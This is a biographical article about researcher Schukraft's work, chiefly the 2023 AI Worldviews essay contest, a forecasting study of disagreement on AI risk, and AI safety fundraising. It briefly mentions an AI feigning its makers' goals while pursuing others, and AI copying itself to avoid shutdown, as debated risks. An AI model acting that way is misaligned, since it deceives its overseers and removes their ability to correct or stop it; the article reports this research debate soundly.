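The farmland report covered breaking up large farms and giving the land to tenants or landless workers. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, this has worked best after a revolution, a war or independence, and with plenty of help such as cheap credit, fertiliser and training. The main benefit seems to be better harvests, but redistribution alone does not guarantee these, and countries can achieve them without it. A donor could do little to create the right political conditions.

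Schukraft also studied ballot initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to put a proposed law to a binding public vote. Campaigners have more control over the wording than they do when lobbying politicians, and can get started more easily. He thought the method deserved more investigation but could not say how much effective altruists should use it. It is not clear whether anyone commissioned this work.

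In forum discussions he considered crop burning in India, where farmers burn stubble to clear their fields quickly between crops. When one user suggested selling the stubble, Schukraft doubted this would work even with willing buyers, because baling it takes either a lot of labour or machines most farmers in the region cannot afford. He was more hopeful about alternatives that protect the soil and could raise later harvests, though he noted that farmers had enough political influence to block reforms they disliked. Rethink Priorities' list of his publications does not include a report on the subject.

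In reply to another user, he described four planned climate projects on how economic models count climate damage, the cost-effectiveness of preventing deforestation, the state of climate philanthropy, and how far carbon offset programmes could grow. It is hard to tell what became of them, because by mid-2022 Rethink Priorities was working more like a consultancy and had not published much of its research on global health and climate (Rethink Priorities, 2022).

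This change brought the researchers closer to decision-makers, as some decision-makers had wanted. According to interviews in late 2021, about half of the funders and charity leaders the organisation hoped to help had improved at least one important decision because of its work. The organisation concluded that it had so far failed to be useful to about a quarter. Some interviewees also said that its staff spent a lot of time on analysis that did not affect any particular decision.

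### Departure in spring 2022

Schukraft left for Open Philanthropy, the funder of the pilot. Coefficient Giving lists his starting date as April 2022. Neither he nor Rethink Priorities seems to have given a public reason for the move. The organisation's entry in Lizka's *EA Organization Updates* (2022), a digest covering April and early May, did not mention his departure.

In 2022, Rethink Priorities hired Melanie Basnak, a neuroscientist who had researched new charity ideas, and Tom Hird, a tobacco policy specialist, as senior research managers in global health (Rethink Priorities, 2022). It is unclear whether either replaced Schukraft as the team's supervisor. The global health department's later director, John Firth, arrived in July 2024, according to Rethink Priorities' *GHD Impact Update*.

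## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, from April 2022

Open Philanthropy, Schukraft's new employer, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It compares causes and recommends grants, and Good Ventures has supplied most of the money, over $4 billion by late 2025. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) linked the change to its plan to work with many more donors.

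Schukraft's first known title there was research fellow. An older staff page from Coefficient Giving describes his job as finding new areas to fund and helping to choose between existing ones. That page still gave this title in September 2025, as does his Effective Altruism Forum profile, so neither shows when he changed jobs. By July 2026, Coefficient Giving listed him as Program Director for Global Catastrophic Risks Partnerships. It also said he had previously worked as a researcher on cause prioritisation, which compares whole problem areas to decide where money should go, and as a grantmaker on AI governance. There is no public sign that his post has changed since July, but Coefficient Giving announced in autumn 2026 that Joe Huston had joined as the new leader of the wider partnerships team.

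### The AI Worldviews Contest

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a competition for essays that challenged its assumptions about AI. FTX collapsed that November. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, published on 21 November, Schukraft (2022) promised a new contest with a smaller prize pool and different judges, partly so that people who had already started essays would not waste their work.

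He and his colleague Peter Favaloro opened it on 10 March 2023. As Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) explained in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, they wanted new considerations that might change the organisation's views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Each essay had to address one of two questions:

- What is the probability that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043?
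- If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

They used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. When an entrant asked what counted as an existential catastrophe, Schukraft suggested recognisable cases such as extinction, dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

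The prizes totaled $225,000, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. A first panel read the essays blind and removed any that were not in good faith. Judges then picked at least 24 finalists and chose the six winners from among them. They based two-thirds of their assessment on whether an essay changed their beliefs and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts involved. The judges were Open Philanthropy staff from its global health and longtermist teams, and they stayed anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their essays to one person's opinions.

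Before reading the essays, the judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the chance of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, at about 5% to 50%. They made these forecasts in early 2023, and AI has advanced very quickly since. By October 2025 leading systems outperformed human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens, and in spring 2026 Coefficient Giving thought AI able to transform the world was quite plausibly only a few years away.

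### Groupthink and the choice of judges

The philosopher David Thorstad asked whether the panel could include outsiders. He thought Open Philanthropy and effective altruists held strong and unusual views about AI, and he later cited research suggesting that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their opinions when they deliberate.

Schukraft shared the concern, calling groupthink "a somewhat underappreciated worry within EA", and hoped the contest would be a small push against it. He expected most entrants to share the staff's basic outlook, and worried that judges would miss an excellent point from someone with a very different outlook because its style and conventions were unfamiliar. The organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to change the staff's thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view.

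Another forum user defended the decision, arguing that only Open Philanthropy could know which arguments it had found informative. Thorstad replied that the arguments staff found compelling might not be the ones that actually were. Both points are fair, but they apply to different stages of the judging. Staff had to decide for themselves whether an essay had changed their minds, but outsiders could still have chosen some of the finalists. That would have put unfamiliar arguments in front of the staff and still left them the final decision.

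### The winning essays

The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft named the winners on 30 September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023).

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will make a sudden leap in ability that leaves its safety training behind |
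| $37,500 | David Wheaton | There is less than a 1% chance that AI will, by default, pretend to share its makers' goals while pursuing others |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past cases can supply a starting estimate of the risk of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably does not threaten humanity's survival |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe makes low-risk futures look more likely |

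Halperin, Mazlish and Chow's argument from interest rates drew the most debate. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Long-term rates had not risen this way, so the three concluded that either AGI was not close or investors with a great deal at stake were wrong.

Several readers thought investors were wrong, since few investors had considered AGI seriously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and was surprised that the judges rated the essay so highly. Matthew Barnett, another forum user, questioned the link to interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring huge returns or longer lives, they might save more, which would push rates down. His objection is the more serious of the two because it means low rates might be weak evidence of what investors expect.

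Bates combined survey answers about each step on the way to an AI catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, objected that the essay treated the answers at each step as independent of those at the other steps. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two steps a 90% chance and another gives each 10%. Their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives only 25%, because it also multiplies one forecaster's answer for one step by the other's answer for the other step.

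The judges rewarded some essays for their clear arguments even though they rejected the conclusions, and Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, he replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff were, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their outlook.

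Another reader then asked whether any essay had changed a judge's estimate or clarified a concept, the tests the organisers had set. Schukraft does not seem to have answered, so it is hard to tell what the contest achieved. Mowshowitz expected much of the effort to go to waste, because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament the institute had run in 2022. In that tournament, AI experts thought human extinction from AI this century was much more likely than skilled general forecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. In his announcement, Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The institute was already a grantee. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for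 it in December 2022, though none specifically for the tournament.

### The adversarial collaboration

In his March 2023 reply to Thorstad, Schukraft had mentioned another project, in which he and others were "engaging directly with smart people who disagree with us about AI risk". He called it an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree. He hoped they would agree on a set of "cruxes", questions whose answers ought to change people's minds.

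This was almost certainly a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its tournament. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for it, and the timing, purpose and method match his description. But the acknowledgements do not mention him, so his part is unclear.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who have strong records of accurate prediction, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

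The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions did not account for all of the concerned group's small shift, as three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

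One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, since they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. If years of progress went by without one, the concerned group would worry less. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5.

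The groups differed less about what AI would eventually be able to do. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Such an outcome could be extinction, a halving of the population or very low human wellbeing. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought more about how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had wiped out others.

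Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The definitions may explain some of it. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind, and found the report's focus on extinction confusing. The result was mixed for Schukraft's purposes, because the project found questions that would change each group's views, but they were mostly different for the two groups.

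### Cause prioritisation and AI governance

After the contest, Schukraft answered a forum question on behalf of a recently formed cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks. The team was comparing grants on advanced AI with grants on biosecurity and pandemics, and making rough cost-effectiveness estimates. It was also considering how to forecast the abilities of the next generation of AI models and test them for danger. Most of the team had made a change of field similar to Schukraft's. He said they had been working on global health and wellbeing less than a year earlier.

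He warned that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about AI, and that Open Philanthropy had no house view on when advanced AI would arrive or how likely it was to end in disaster. One possible remedy was to survey senior staff regularly and see how widely their views differed.

Schukraft had been reading about the dangers of AI since at least 2015, but he does not seem to have published his own probability of catastrophe. His remark about the contest winners suggests that he was more worried than they were, but how much more is unclear because the judges' estimates differed by a factor of ten.

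Even less is public about his time as an AI governance grantmaker, and it is not clear which grants he handled. The team funded work on national policy, international coordination and the rules that AI companies set for themselves. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the team launched its first open call for proposals in 2024.

### Finding other funders

Open Philanthropy's partnerships work began in earnest in 2024, when Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending that would let its founders give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. This left Open Philanthropy with more capacity to help other donors, who provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed that year. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million on its advice, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

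Schukraft's part of this work covers AI safety and biosecurity. A spring 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, describes a team that works with more than two dozen donors. Staff learn what a donor cares about, suggest projects that lack money, and later report on what the grants achieved. They also help start new organisations. The donors usually pay the projects directly, so staff mainly advise donors rather than raise money for Coefficient Giving's own funds.

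Coefficient Giving expected to allocate about $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks in 2026, and said its biggest bottleneck was a shortage of people to assess grants, not a shortage of funding. Its case for more donors therefore depends largely on who gives the money.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that a policy group's funders affect its influence. A conservative group benefits from having recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and certain conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for it.

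Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one funder. Suppose a think tank will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere. Good Ventures can then give it at most $1 million. If a new donor contributes $200,000, Good Ventures can give $200,000 more.

For these reasons, Coefficient Giving estimates that it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It did not publish a calculation to support this estimate, and it has an interest in attracting donors. The argument about political influence is persuasive for policy groups but weaker for laboratory research, where the source of the money matters less.

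Coefficient Giving also wants other funders to correct its mistakes. It admits it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad a smaller fund had already been paying for some of this work. The forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that the field relies too much on one organisation, which gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder.

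Schukraft's team can only partly reduce this dependence. A think tank with ten donors is safer if one of them leaves, but if all ten follow Coefficient Giving's advice, they may share its blind spots. Coefficient Giving recognises the value of independent advice and has welcomed other advisers, such as Longview Philanthropy. These arguments are his employer's, and Schukraft does not seem to have published his own argument for the work.

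Some of the new donors are likely to come from the AI industry. The 2026 advertisement sought someone who could deal as an equal with major San Francisco Bay Area donors who have deep technical backgrounds in AI. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders planned to give away 80% of theirs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next large increase in safety funding to such stock market listings. That money would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but more dependent on the financial success of companies whose products many grantees exist to scrutinise.
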